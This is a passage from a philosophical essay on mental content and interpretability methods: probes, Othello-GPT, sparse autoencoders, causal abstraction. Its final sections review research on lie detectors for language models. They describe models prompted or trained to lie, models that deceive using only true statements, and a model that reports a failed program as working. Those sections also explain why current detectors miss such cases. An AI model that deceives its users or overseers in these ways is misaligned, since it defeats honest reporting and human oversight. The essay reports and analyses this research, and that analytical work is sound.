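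In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir also suggests that computation and content are more closely linked than Egan allows. Egan could answer by appealing to how later components respond to the voltages. If they respond to middle voltages as they do to low ones, the "and" description explains their behaviour, and we have causal grounds for choosing it. But if some respond to middle voltages as they do to low ones, and others as they do to high ones, there may be no single function that the original component computes.

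### Face cells and the case for content

Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, accepts Egan's standards for including content in a theory and argues that one neuroscience study meets them. Under these standards, scientists must use content to tell internal states apart, so that a change of content would change what the system does or how it does it. Something other than convenience must also determine the content.

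In the 2017 study, Le Chang and Doris Tsao recorded from face-responsive cells in macaques' brains. They marked landmarks by hand on 200 photographs of faces and used the landmarks' positions to extract 25 measures of shape. One of these combined the hairline, the width of the face and the height of the eyes. Another 25 measures described appearance, such as the texture of the skin, independently of shape. Each face became a list of 50 numbers, x₁ to x₅₀. A cell's response was roughly a dot product, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅₀x₅₀, where the weights describe how strongly that cell responds to each measure. From the responses of about 200 cells, Chang and Tsao could reconstruct, with high accuracy, the face a monkey was looking at.

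Some cells responded mainly to shape and others mainly to appearance. Heemskerk argues that both kinds compute the same function, a dot product, and differ only in what they encode. Location doesn't separate them either, because both brain areas contained some cells of each kind. So the scientists must have distinguished them by content.

Egan could reply that the cells compute different functions because they have different weights. Heemskerk answers that no mathematical principle determines the weights, which scientists find by observing how each cell responds to features of faces. This is true, but it doesn't seem to be enough. We find the stiffness of a spring by hanging masses on it, and a physicist can then describe the spring without mentioning the masses.

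Heemskerk has a better reply to the claim that the choice of content is pragmatic. Faces usually come with hands, so a face cell's activity also correlates with hands, but the cell couldn't represent hands if its inputs carried no information about them. A state also can't represent more than later parts of the brain can extract from it, which may be less than an experimenter can extract. These limits don't depend on what anyone wants to explain. They also help with the puzzle of whether a system represents green or grue. As Neander pointed out, a device for detecting grue would need a green detector, a blue detector and a clock. If a system has no clock, we have a reason to say it represents green, whether or not green is more natural than grue.

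However, Egan's ecological component can include a causal limit on what a state can carry without her calling that limit content. Content would add a standard of correctness, and it isn't clear that encoding and decoding supply one. If a shape cell responds to a mannequin with the right hairline, it has encoded the hairline successfully, and nothing in the code makes this a mistake about faces. Heemskerk agrees with Egan that describing these cells as representing faces is only a gloss, because Chang and Tsao never gave "face" a technical definition. By that reasoning, many everyday labels that researchers give to directions in language models would be glosses too.

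### Small networks that multiply

Egan's view looks strongest where the task is purely mathematical. Researchers have trained small networks to combine the members of a group, which is a set with an operation that follows a few rules. For example, the six ways of rearranging three cards form a group, because doing one rearrangement after another always gives one of the six. The network receives two arbitrary symbols, a and b, and has to produce the symbol for ab, which means doing b and then a. Five cards have 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible pairs of symbols.

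Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained such networks by a method that assigns each rearrangement g a matrix ρ(g) such that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). Mathematicians call this assignment a "representation" of the group, and call it "irreducible" if it doesn't split into smaller ones. "Representation" in this sense has nothing to do with content. For three cards, we can label the corners of an equilateral triangle 1, 2 and 3, and let each matrix rotate or flip the triangle to rearrange the corners.

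On their account, the network computes ρ(ab) and scores each possible answer c by the trace of the product ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), which is the sum of the numbers on its diagonal. If c is the right answer, c⁻¹ undoes ab, so the product leaves the triangle where it was and its trace is 2. If c is wrong, the product is either a rotation, with a trace of −1, or a flip, with a trace of 0, so the right answer gets the highest score.

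*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives a different explanation of networks trained on rearrangements of five and six items. The six rearrangements of three cards, for example, can be sorted into three pairs by where they send the top card, and each pair is a coset. If b sends the top card to the middle and a sends the middle card to the bottom, then ab sends the top card to the bottom, whatever happens to the other two. A network that combines enough such facts can identify ab without multiplying any matrices.

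Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found a more complete description that made sense of both accounts. The triangle shows how they fit together. If an arrow points from the centre to the top corner, each of the six matrices sends it to one of the three corners, and exactly two matrices send it to each corner. Those two matrices belong to the same coset. A unit that measures how far the moved arrow points in some direction therefore uses the matrices, but it also gives the same value for every member of a coset.

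They then tested their description by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for a network in less time than it would take to check every question. For networks trained on five items, the proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy in 45% of cases. The two earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee. McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, extended the idea to modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face. They argued that the networks' units respond to approximate cosets, and that solutions earlier researchers had taken for different algorithms are versions of the same one.

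None of these researchers needed to know what the symbols stood for outside the network. They agreed on the function and disagreed about the steps in between, which on Egan's view belong to the theory rather than the gloss. The disagreement was real, and they made progress on it by examining the networks and testing what they could prove from their descriptions. If someone now asks whether a unit represents an arrow or a coset, Egan can say that both describe the same pattern of causes. That seems right, because the answer makes no difference to what we could predict about the network.

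Peacocke could point out that this explanation relies on group theory throughout. Each member of a group is plausibly the one it is because of how it combines with the others, and every step above relies on such facts. So even here, the theory describes what makes the things in the domain what they are. But it does so because the domain is the mathematics the network carries out. A system that gives the right products is multiplying in any environment, whereas a system that computes Marr's function in the wrong environment isn't seeing. Egan described theories of arithmetical abilities as obvious exceptions to her claim that contents should usually be wide.

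The history is also evidence against a simple version of the knowledge claim. The first two teams both understood groups very well, but they gave different accounts of the same kind of network. More mathematics helped reconcile the accounts, but researchers still had to look inside the networks.

### A network that acts on the world

Suppose a network drives a forklift in a warehouse. It calculates d = 600/w, where w is the width in pixels of a pallet in the camera image, and slows down as d gets smaller. The warehouse's pallets are all 1.2 metres wide, and with this camera, d equals the distance to the pallet in metres. When a pallet looks 100 pixels wide, it is 6 metres away. Then someone delivers pallets half as wide. One of them looks 100 pixels wide at a distance of 3 metres, the network calculates 6 as before, and the forklift hits the pallet.

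Egan's theory explains the crash. The network computed the same function as always, but d no longer correlated with distance. A proof like that of Wu and colleagues could guarantee that the network divides correctly, but to know whether the forklift will stop in time, the warehouse manager needs the ecological component, which includes facts about pallets, lenses and distances. The explanation uses some geometry, which Peacocke might count as part of the metaphysics of distance, but a lightweight view of distance like Lee's is enough.

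"The network misjudged the distance" is then a natural gloss. An engineer repairing the camera software might instead say that d represents the pallet's width in the image, in which case the network made no mistake. Egan can accept both descriptions, but she can't say that the network was wrong about the distance independently of what we wanted from it. A defender of Shea's theory can say this, if training rewarded the network for stopping in time and did so because d matched the distance. The manager can fix the forklift on either view, since the mismatch between 6 and 3 metres doesn't depend on anyone's purposes.

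## What probes, feature labels and interventions take for granted

Egan and Shea disagree about whether a network can be wrong about a distance regardless of anyone's purposes, but on both views somebody has to propose "distance" as a label. Interpretability researchers arrive at labels by a few standard methods. Each requires the researcher to describe the domain as well as the network, and the result depends on that description.

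### The labels that train a probe

*Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, describes a probe as a function that predicts some property of an input from a network's activations at a given layer. To train the probe, a researcher first has to choose the property and label a set of inputs with its correct values. The review points out that the probe's score depends on the choice of function and labelled inputs as well as on the network.

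Assumptions about the domain enter a probing study through the labels. Researchers train the probe on these labels and score it against them, so a high score shows only that the activations are enough to reproduce the labels. If someone sorting animals into fish and non-fish labels whales as fish, a probe that does the same will get a perfect score.

Labels also can't separate properties that always go together. If every animal with a heart also has kidneys, a probe for hearts has the same labels as a probe for kidneys.

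Someone labelling inputs for a property has to know which inputs have it, or where to look that up, but doesn't need a theory of the property. For example, they can copy a city's latitude from an atlas without any opinion about what space is.

### Othello-GPT in black and white

The board game Othello is useful for testing probes because a short program can supply perfect labels. Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour.

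Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained two versions of Othello-GPT, the network that learned the game from lists of moves. Each had eight layers, with 512 activations per move in each layer, and one token for each of the 60 squares that players can fill (the four in the centre start full). One learned from championship games and the other from 20 million games of randomly chosen legal moves. The version trained on random games had an illegal top prediction 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network.

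Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. The table gives the lowest error rate that each type of probe reached in any layer.

| Network | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

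The linear probes did only slightly better on the trained networks than on the untrained one. The non-linear probes, which had one hidden layer, did far better. The team concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board, and that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

To test whether the network used this information, they altered its activations until the probe's output was a board B′ that differed from the real board in a single square. Each step replaced the activations x with x − α∂L/∂x, where L measures how far the probe's output is from B′ and α is a small number. They had to repeat this in several layers, because later layers would otherwise have received information about the real board.

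If N moves were legal on the altered board, they compared these with the network's N most probable moves and counted each missing legal move and each included illegal move as an error. The average was 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. On 1,000 boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce, the average was 0.06 with the intervention and 2.59 without it.

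The impossible boards matter for a theory of content because no list of moves leads to one. The network therefore can't have acquired a state for the whole board by correlation, and training can't have rewarded it for handling that board correctly. The best explanation is that the network has a separate state for each square and combines these states in new ways, as we combine familiar words in a new sentence. Training could still have given the separate states their contents.

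### Mine and yours

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the network trained on random games with new labels. They labelled a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, a linear probe's error rate fell to 0.4% in the best layer. With black and white labels, the error rate in their tests never fell below 25% for linear probes and went as low as 1.3% for non-linear probes.

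Algebra explains the difference. Let m be 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, t be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's, and c be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. Then c = m × t.

Suppose the network has one direction for m and another for t. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum, am + bt + k, and output "black" when the sum is positive. The disc is black when m and t are both 1 or both −1, so a + b + k and −a − b + k must both be positive. These add up to 2k, so k must be positive. But the disc is white in the other two cases, so a − b + k and −a + b + k must both be negative. These also add up to 2k, so k would have to be negative too, and therefore no linear probe can get all four cases right.

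The linear probes' scores fit this explanation. About 53% of squares were empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 76% of the time. A non-linear probe can multiply m by t, so it may have computed colours that the network never did.

Nanda and colleagues also changed the network's predictions more simply by adding a multiple of the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the activations in every layer. This led to an average of 0.10 errors when they changed a disc's owner and 0.02 when they removed a disc. They also found that some attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier tokens, attended only to every other move. This suggests that the network distinguishes the two players' moves by how many turns back each one was.

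The basic result doesn't seem to be limited to one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy using an unsupervised method. The method needs no labels for training, but measuring its accuracy still requires a correct description of the board.

### Did the content change?

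Suppose a black disc stays on square E6 for several moves. Its colour doesn't change, but it alternates between "mine" and "yours" as the players take turns. The activation along the direction that Nanda and colleagues found alternates in the same way. So "mine" and "black" are different contents, even though they coincide whenever Black is to move, and "mine" is the better label for that direction.

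The new labels hardly changed the content attributed to the layer as a whole. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can work out the colours from "mine" and "yours", and vice versa, so the original claim that Othello-GPT represents the board still holds. The new labels overturned a claim about the vehicle, namely that the representation was essentially non-linear. It had looked that way because the researchers had trained the probes to predict colours.

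We can define either vocabulary in terms of the other and whose turn it is, much as we can define "green" and "grue" in terms of each other. Lewis would look for the more natural property, but here we can examine the network instead. It has a fixed direction that works for "mine" on both players' turns, but none that does for "black".

Sometimes the facts about a network don't settle which of two descriptions of its representations is correct. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that computes gravity and has a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. We could say that the neuron represents distance non-linearly or squared distance linearly. They suggest that "what constitutes a natural feature may be in the eye of the beholder", using "feature" for what is represented, not for the neuron. That seems right for distance, because a distance and its square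 always determine each other. It is less convincing for Othello, where the same disc can be mine or yours depending on whose turn it is.

The direction for "empty" raises a different problem. In the first layer, it points roughly opposite to what the attention heads add once a move to that square has appeared in the list (the average cosine similarity is −0.862, where −1 is exactly opposite). The direction could therefore represent either that the square is empty or that its token has not appeared in the text so far, and in every legal game these are true at the same times.

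No one placed discs on a board in the 20 million random games, so an empty square in one of them may simply be a square that the list of moves does not include yet. If so, the labels "empty" and "not yet listed" describe the same fact, and there is no need to decide whether the model represents the text or the world. That the labels describe the same fact is a claim about what Othello positions are, and we need it only if we insist on choosing between them.

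### How an autoencoder unit gets its name

A sparse autoencoder learns without labels, so domain concepts are introduced later, when a person or another language model describes the passages that most strongly activate a unit. Researchers usually test the description by measuring how well it predicts the unit's activation on new passages.

A unit's label depends on the text used to find its strongest examples. If the only suspension bridge mentioned in that text is the Golden Gate Bridge, a unit for suspension bridges and a unit for that bridge will have the same strongest examples. "The Golden Gate Bridge" refers to a particular structure in California because of how English speakers use the phrase, and a describer who uses it as a label takes that reference for granted. Testing how well the label predicts activations can't justify this wording, because "the bridge from San Francisco to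 Marin County" would predict the same ones. A good score also doesn't show that training gave the unit a purpose, since units from untrained networks can score well too.

The labels also depend on the number of units. Williams and colleagues discuss "feature splitting", in which different choices in building an autoencoder lead researchers to find more or fewer units, with narrower or broader meanings. This is a problem only if there is one correct way to divide up the network. They doubt there is, because biologists study organs, cells and molecules without treating any one level as the real one. They recommend judging each division by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention.

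That advice is sensible, but some of these choices have definite answers. Suppose a network processes shapes that are red, green or blue, and round, square or triangular. It might have six directions, one for each colour and one for each shape. A large autoencoder could instead learn nine units, one for each combination, such as "red circle" or "green square", and all nine labels could pass the test. But if a researcher removes the "red" direction and the network's answers about red circles, squares and triangles all change in the same way, that is evidence for the six directions. An autoencoder with even more units could describe its training data perfectly, without explaining any of it, by learning one unit for each example.

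Some hopes for AI safety depend on a more ambitious idea, the strong feature hypothesis. It says that a network's whole computation consists of operations on directions, each standing for one concept that people can understand. If that were true, researchers could in principle list all the directions and check whether any of them was dangerous. There are good reasons to doubt it:

- A program that repeats a step ten times needs a variable to keep count, and the variable need not correspond to anything in the program's input or output. A network could have directions like this, and their strongest examples would tell us little.
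- One quantity can be spread over many units. Ten units in Claude 3.5 Haiku each covered a stretch of the character-count curve, and none of them represented the count by itself.
- It isn't clear what one concept is. "Greyhound" could be a concept of its own or a combination of "dog" and several other things, and the autoencoder's size may settle which we find.
- A system can behave according to a rule without having a part that represents the rule. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a chess program that always tried to get its queen out early, although nothing in its code said so.

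The last objection is the most serious for safety, because if a network's tendency to deceive people were like the program's tendency with its queen, a complete list of directions might not include it. These objections don't count against the weaker claim that many directions represent recognisable things, which is well supported.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat features as the variables in a network's computation and compare them to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit before they could find them. On their view, an explanation is faithful when its intermediate values closely match the network's activations at each layer, not merely when it predicts the right outputs. This standard is stricter than the one used to score labels. But values such as "red" and "mine" aren't lists of numbers, so we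 can't say whether they match the activations without a way to translate between the two.

### Swapping states between inputs

Causal abstraction makes that translation precise. A researcher writes an algorithm that might explain how the network does a task, with named variables for the intermediate steps. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network.

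*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses the sentence "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". One simple algorithm for this task has a single variable, V, which records whether the first or second friend is giving. The algorithm then answers with the other friend's name.

An interchange intervention tests this algorithm as follows:

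1. The researcher chooses a base sentence, such as the one about the mango, and a source sentence in which the first friend is giving.
2. In the algorithm, V takes its value from the source sentence while everything else comes from the base. The answer changes from "Juana" to "Kristi".
3. In the network, an alignment map φ converts the activations of a layer into new coordinates, and the researcher assigns some of these to V. Those coordinates take their values from the source sentence, and the rest keep their values from the base.
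4. The inverse of φ converts the coordinates back into activations, and the network finishes its computation.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps, on held-out pairs of inputs, in which the network produces the same output as the algorithm.

The researcher describes the domain twice in this method, by choosing the variables and by choosing the inputs. Othello illustrates why the inputs matter. Suppose we swap the "mine" direction for E6 between two positions. If black is to move in both, the swap carries over the disc's colour as well as its owner, so an algorithm with the variable "E6 is black" predicts the result as well as one with "E6 is mine". If black is to move in one and white in the other, the swap carries over the owner but not the colour. A researcher who used only the first kind of pair couldn't tell the two algorithms apart.

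### When any algorithm fits

Sutter and colleagues prove that the method becomes trivial if φ can be any invertible function. In that case, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that does the task, for swaps whose values come from actual inputs. The proof makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, even an infinite one. This is true of text.
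2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
3. In every layer, there are some activations that would lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
5. The network gives the right answers on the task.

Under the second and third assumptions, the map alone can make the network fit the algorithm. If each input leaves the network in its own unique state, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from that state and look up the value that V should have. If a swap produces a combination of coordinates that no single input would produce, the map can convert it into activations that lead to whatever answer the algorithm requires, because some such activations always exist.

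Any suitable network can implement a given algorithm if we are free to invent the map between them. This resembles Newman's objection to structural theories, except that here we invent the map rather than the relations.

The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that couldn't do the task. On sentences like the one about the mango, only the two larger Pythia models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, had learned to give the right name. Yet with non-linear maps, interchange intervention accuracy was perfect for randomly initialised models of every size. The 410-million-parameter model began learning the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map gave nearly perfect accuracy at every stage. In a second task, a small network had to determine whether the items matched in both of two pairs or in neither. Interchange intervention accuracy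 for untrained networks was above 80% on this task.

Proving that a map exists doesn't guarantee that anyone can find it, and in one case Sutter and colleagues couldn't. They tested an algorithm for the second task that begins by copying the first item, and accuracy stayed around 50% with every kind of map they tried. They think their maps weren't powerful enough.

Restricting φ to linear maps makes the results informative again, because a linear map in their experiments can only rotate or reflect the activation space, so it can't look up answers for individual inputs. With this restriction, accuracy on the mango sentences rose during training roughly as the model's own performance did. But the restriction assumes that networks encode information linearly, and there is evidence that they don't always. The team also couldn't give a formal reason for preferring linear maps, and noted that even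 these sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task.

A more promising requirement is that the map should work on new cases. The non-linear map failed when the sentences used to test it shared no names with those used to fit it. A map that captures how the network tracks who is giving should work whatever the giver's name is.

Both restrictions concern the network and the map, not bridges, names or board games. But a linearity restriction can't be applied until somebody has chosen the variables. Othello-GPT represents "mine" linearly but not "black", and the imagined gravity network represents squared distance linearly but not distance. A rule that allows only linear maps therefore selects a format for the vehicle relative to the researcher's choice of variables.

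### Harding's conditions for representation

None of these methods defines representation. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding tries to connect them to a definition. On the account that Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes, a pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three conditions:

- **Information**: the activations carry information about the property.
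- **Use**: the network uses that information to do its task.
- **Misrepresentation**: the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi state the first condition in terms of mutual information, which Yetman writes as I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y). H(X) is our average uncertainty about X, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know Y. Suppose a disc on E6 is equally likely to be black or white on either player's turn, so our uncertainty about its colour is one bit. If we learn that the disc is mine but not whose turn it is, black and white are still equally likely. The "mine" direction by itself therefore carries no information about colour, although the whole layer carries one bit if it also records whose turn it is. So one vehicle in a network can meet the first condition for colour while another does not.

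Interventions test the second condition, and Othello-GPT clearly meets it. It also seems to meet the third. After a researcher alters the network's internal state for E6, it predicts moves as though the disc there belonged to the other player, even though the list of moves it was given implies that it doesn't.

Errors that arise without interference are harder to classify. The best linear probe has an error rate of 0.4% over 64 squares, so it gets about one square wrong in every four positions. When it does, either the network has misrepresented the square or the probe has misread the network. Late in a game, the probes become less accurate, and the network often settles on the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it settles on the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network may have a shortcut for crowded boards that makes the full position unnecessary, or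 that its computation of the full position may fail. We would more readily call the result misrepresentation in the second case. But to say what a state is supposed to do, we need something like Shea's account of functions, which Harding's conditions don't supply.

Yetman's similar list of conditions omits misrepresentation. He offers the conditions as sufficient for representation but doesn't claim that they are necessary. The omission makes the list easier to apply, since a researcher can check for information and causal influence without deciding what would count as a mistake, but it leaves the disjunction problem unsolved.

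Both lists give ways to test content that someone has already proposed. For the same direction in Othello-GPT, "empty" will pass, and so will "not yet in the list".

### A vocabulary or a theory

All three methods need a vocabulary, a set of words that somebody can apply correctly to the inputs. This is different from a theory of what makes the words apply. Li and colleagues knew the rules of Othello and labelled their data correctly, but using "black" and "white" as labels still led them to a wrong conclusion about the network's format. Changing the labels to "mine" and "yours" required no new discovery about the game.

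The knowledge claim therefore fails for each method. Someone naming an autoencoder unit only needs to recognise references to the bridge, and someone testing an algorithm on the mango sentences only needs to see who is giving. Othello is the closest to an exception, because the program that labels the squares follows the rules of the game, and those rules make each position what it is. But a researcher could copy the positions from an Othello website without learning the rules.

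None of the methods presupposes the dependence claim either. They would give the same results for the language models trained on the matching books of Earth and Twin Earth, whether or not those models' contents differ. Probes are a partial exception, because their labels can come from measurements of the domain. If the cities were all in different places but the texts about them were the same, a probe for latitude would have different labels and might do much worse. But its accuracy would measure how well the activations match the cities' real locations, and we would still need a theory of content to determine whether the network was representing those locations badly or representing something else well.

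The explanation claim is about what makes a label correct, so a method can work whether or not the claim is true. Researchers can use a probe for "mine" without deciding between Peacocke and his critics. The claim matters when we ask why that label fits. A move in Othello is legal if it traps the opponent's discs, whatever colour they are. If we swapped all the colours and whose turn it was, the same moves would be legal. A network that learns to predict legal moves can therefore treat black's turns and white's turns alike, provided it tracks which discs belong to the player whose turn it is. This explanation relies on the rule that makes a move legal, which is a small piece of metaphysics in Peacocke's sense. For the Golden Gate Bridge unit, the explanation would rely on how people write about the bridge, and it's much less clear that it would need an account of what makes something a bridge.

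## Truth, deception, wrongness and things that do not exist

Nobody seriously disputes what makes a disc black or a line 42 characters long, but philosophers disagree about what truth, deception and wrongness are. AI safety researchers are eager to find representations of all three inside a network. Unicorns and phlogiston pose a different problem because they don't exist, though we know roughly what they would be.

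### Probes for truth

If a language model has a direction that is active on true sentences, researchers might use it to catch the model saying things it knows to be false. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested two early methods for finding one. Azaria and Mitchell trained a probe on sentences labelled true or false. Burns and colleagues did without labels. They gave a model two versions of each statement, x⁺, which calls the statement true, and x⁻, which calls it false, and trained a probe p to make this quantity as small as possible:

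[p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) − 1]² + [min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))]²

The first part is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero when one of them is 0. The idea is that exactly one of the two versions is correct, so a probe for truth should give one a probability near 1 and the other a probability near 0.

Levinstein and Herrmann reported that both methods "fail to generalize in very basic ways". According to *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, a post about the same work, they tested the methods on LLaMA 30b, which is now several generations old. They also argued that the methods would probably fail for conceptual reasons, even if language models have beliefs.

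One reason for doubt is that the formula can't explain why a probe would end up tracking truth. Any rule that picks exactly one version from each pair scores equally well, including a rule that always picks the wrong one. For example, many people falsely believe that goldfish remember things for only three seconds. For this statement, a perfect probe for truth gives 0 to "true" and 1 to "false", a perfect probe for popular belief gives 1 and 0, and both score zero.

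What people are likely to say differs from both what is true and what people believe. A dinner guest will probably say that the food was delicious, whether or not it was and whether or not anyone believes her. Everybody correctly believes that a goldfish is not an umbrella, but hardly anyone says so.

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested differences like these in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They told three language models to play 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther, an astronomer who follows Ptolemy and a chemist who believes in phlogiston. For each character, they asked about 100 yes-or-no questions that the character would get wrong. They also collected the correct answers each model gave as an ordinary helpful assistant, for a total of 8,916 answers.

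They then ran eight earlier probes on the answers. A probe could succeed on this test just by detecting whether the model was playing a character, so they also ran a second version that placed the true and false answers after the same instructions to play the character. Many of the probes failed, especially on the second version.

Von Klinski and colleagues built three more tests to find out what the probes were tracking. Each test separates truth from something that usually accompanies it.

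| What usually goes with truth | How the test separates them |
|---|---|
| Being a likely answer | Earlier examples reward wrong answers, so the model comes to expect another wrong answer |
| Fitting the character's beliefs | The model plays Nora, who believes that 7 × 6 = 13 but may not say so |
| Following instructions | The model has to put 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choice is between "(13)" and "[11]" |

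Each of the eight probes failed at least one of these tests. The team trained a new linear probe on elementary facts and on answers that conflict with instructions, and it passed all three.

### Does this take a theory of truth?

None of these tests relied on a theory of truth, and the progress came from better test cases. Some philosophers think a sentence is true because it corresponds to a fact. Others, including Horwich, think there is little more to say about truth than that "7 × 6 = 42" is true if and only if 7 × 6 = 42. Both sides will label the sums the same way.

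Von Klinski and colleagues excluded every question that the ordinary assistant got wrong, so the true answer was always the one the assistant would normally give. On the remaining questions, a probe for what the assistant believes would do just as well as a probe for truth. That suits their aim of detecting when a model contradicts its own usual view. But anyone who wants to call the direction "truth" should also test it on questions that the model sincerely gets wrong.

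New cases cannot rule out the possibility that a direction represents whether someone can establish that a sentence is true, rather than whether it is true. People can only label a sentence "true" if they have some way of establishing its truth, so every true sentence in a dataset has both properties. The two may be the same property if Dummett is right, but they differ if, as his opponents hold, some truths are beyond anyone's reach. Since no labelled example could show which one a direction represents, a researcher who insisted on an answer would need a theory of truth, though someone who only wants to catch lies can leave the question open.

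Fiction creates a smaller difficulty. "Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street" is true in the stories, but no such man ever lived there. One of the 15 characters belongs to the ruling party in George Orwell's novel *1984* and has to say whether British law permits only one political party. Von Klinski and colleagues judge the answer by real British law. They could decide to measure that without a theory of fiction.

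Goldstein and Levinstein point out that training puts no direct pressure on a network to represent truth. Why, then, would it have a direction for truth at all? *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* argues that we should often expect systems to track the truth as a means to other goals. For instance, a model will predict the worked answers in a physics textbook better if it can distinguish good physics from bad. But to predict posts on a flat-earth forum, it needs information about what flat-earthers believe. On a theory like Shea's, whether a direction represents truth or popular opinion may therefore depend on which of them explained the model's success, and that may vary with its training text.

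### What a deception label assumes

Training a probe to detect deception requires examples of it, and nobody can pick these out from the words alone. "Your parcel has arrived" is a lie if the speaker thinks it hasn't, and a mistake if she has misread the tracking page. A researcher therefore has to decide what deception is before labelling any examples.

Many researchers start from the philosopher Don Fallis's account of lying, on which a liar states something she believes to be false. Applying this to a language model requires knowing what the model believes, and researchers have found different substitutes for that knowledge. To train its probes, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer about something it otherwise gets right. The instructions stand in for an intention, and the usual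 right answer stands in for a belief. Von Klinski and colleagues instead sample five answers from the ordinary assistant when it has no incentive to lie, and treat what it consistently says as its "default belief". They count any reply that contradicts this belief as a lie, even if the reply suits the character the model is playing.

These definitions agree about simple cases but not about others:

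| Case | States what it believes false | Told to deceive, and wrong about something it usually gets right | Contradicts its default belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to deceive, a model says that Paris is in Spain | Lie | Lie | Lie |
| Told to play a phlogiston chemist, it says that burning wood gives off phlogiston | Depends whose belief counts | Not a lie | Lie |
| With no instructions to deceive, it reports that a program works when it has recorded that the program failed | Lie | Not a lie | Lie |
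| It misleads someone by saying only true things | Not a lie | Not a lie | Not a lie |

An actor who says on stage that he has murdered the king isn't lying, so it sounds odd to call the phlogiston chemist a liar. Von Klinski and colleagues accept that such answers aren't clear examples of deception, but count them as deception anyway because the user reads the same falsehood whatever the reason for it. This makes sense for a warning system. But if someone later calls the resulting direction "the deception feature", readers will assume that the model has a hidden motive, even though an answer could be labelled deceptive without one.

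*Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) addresses the last row. A seller who is asked whether a used car has ever been in an accident might answer that it passed its inspection last week. The answer may be true and still be an attempt to deceive. Berger tested three open-source models and found that some of them could reliably deceive without saying anything false. A probe that detects only false statements will miss such cases, however well it works.

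Establishing what a model believes has turned out to be a serious practical obstacle. Cooney (2026) argues in *Did you lie?* that a proper test of a lie detector needs models that verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. A post about the research, with the same title, reports that most existing models trained for such tests don't meet that standard. Cooney therefore trained 13 new models. He checked their hidden beliefs by reading their chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering, and checked that the beliefs carried over to new tasks.

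Cooney compared four lie detectors: two activation probes, a detector based on the probabilities of the model's words, and a second language model that read the chains of thought. Across 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters, all four did better on more capable models when prompts told the models to lie. On the 13 models trained to lie, the first three detectors did much worse. Only the second language model still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (guessing would give 0.5), and that result is partly an artefact, because Cooney had selected models whose beliefs showed up in their chains of thought. He concludes that present detectors cannot support confident claims about what models believe.

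This is the best case so far for the knowledge claim, that an interpreter must already have a true metaphysics of the domain. A person can't label transcripts as deceptive without some view about what deceiving involves, though she can label pictures of bridges without any view about what makes something a bridge. Her view of deceiving can be incomplete. Everyone knows that lying has something to do with saying what you don't believe, which is enough to classify the Paris case but not the phlogiston chemist, where we would have to say whether a role-played belief is the model's own.

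Deception is also unusual because an account of what it is has to mention beliefs, which already have content. A metaphysics-first view of deception is still possible, because those beliefs need not be about deception. A small child can break a cup and deny touching it before she has any idea of what deceiving is. To explain why this was deception, we need to mention only her beliefs about the cup and what she wants her parents to think. On this view, though, researchers can't settle whether a direction represents the model's own deception until they have settled what some of its other states represent.

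### Wrongness and Moral Twin Earth

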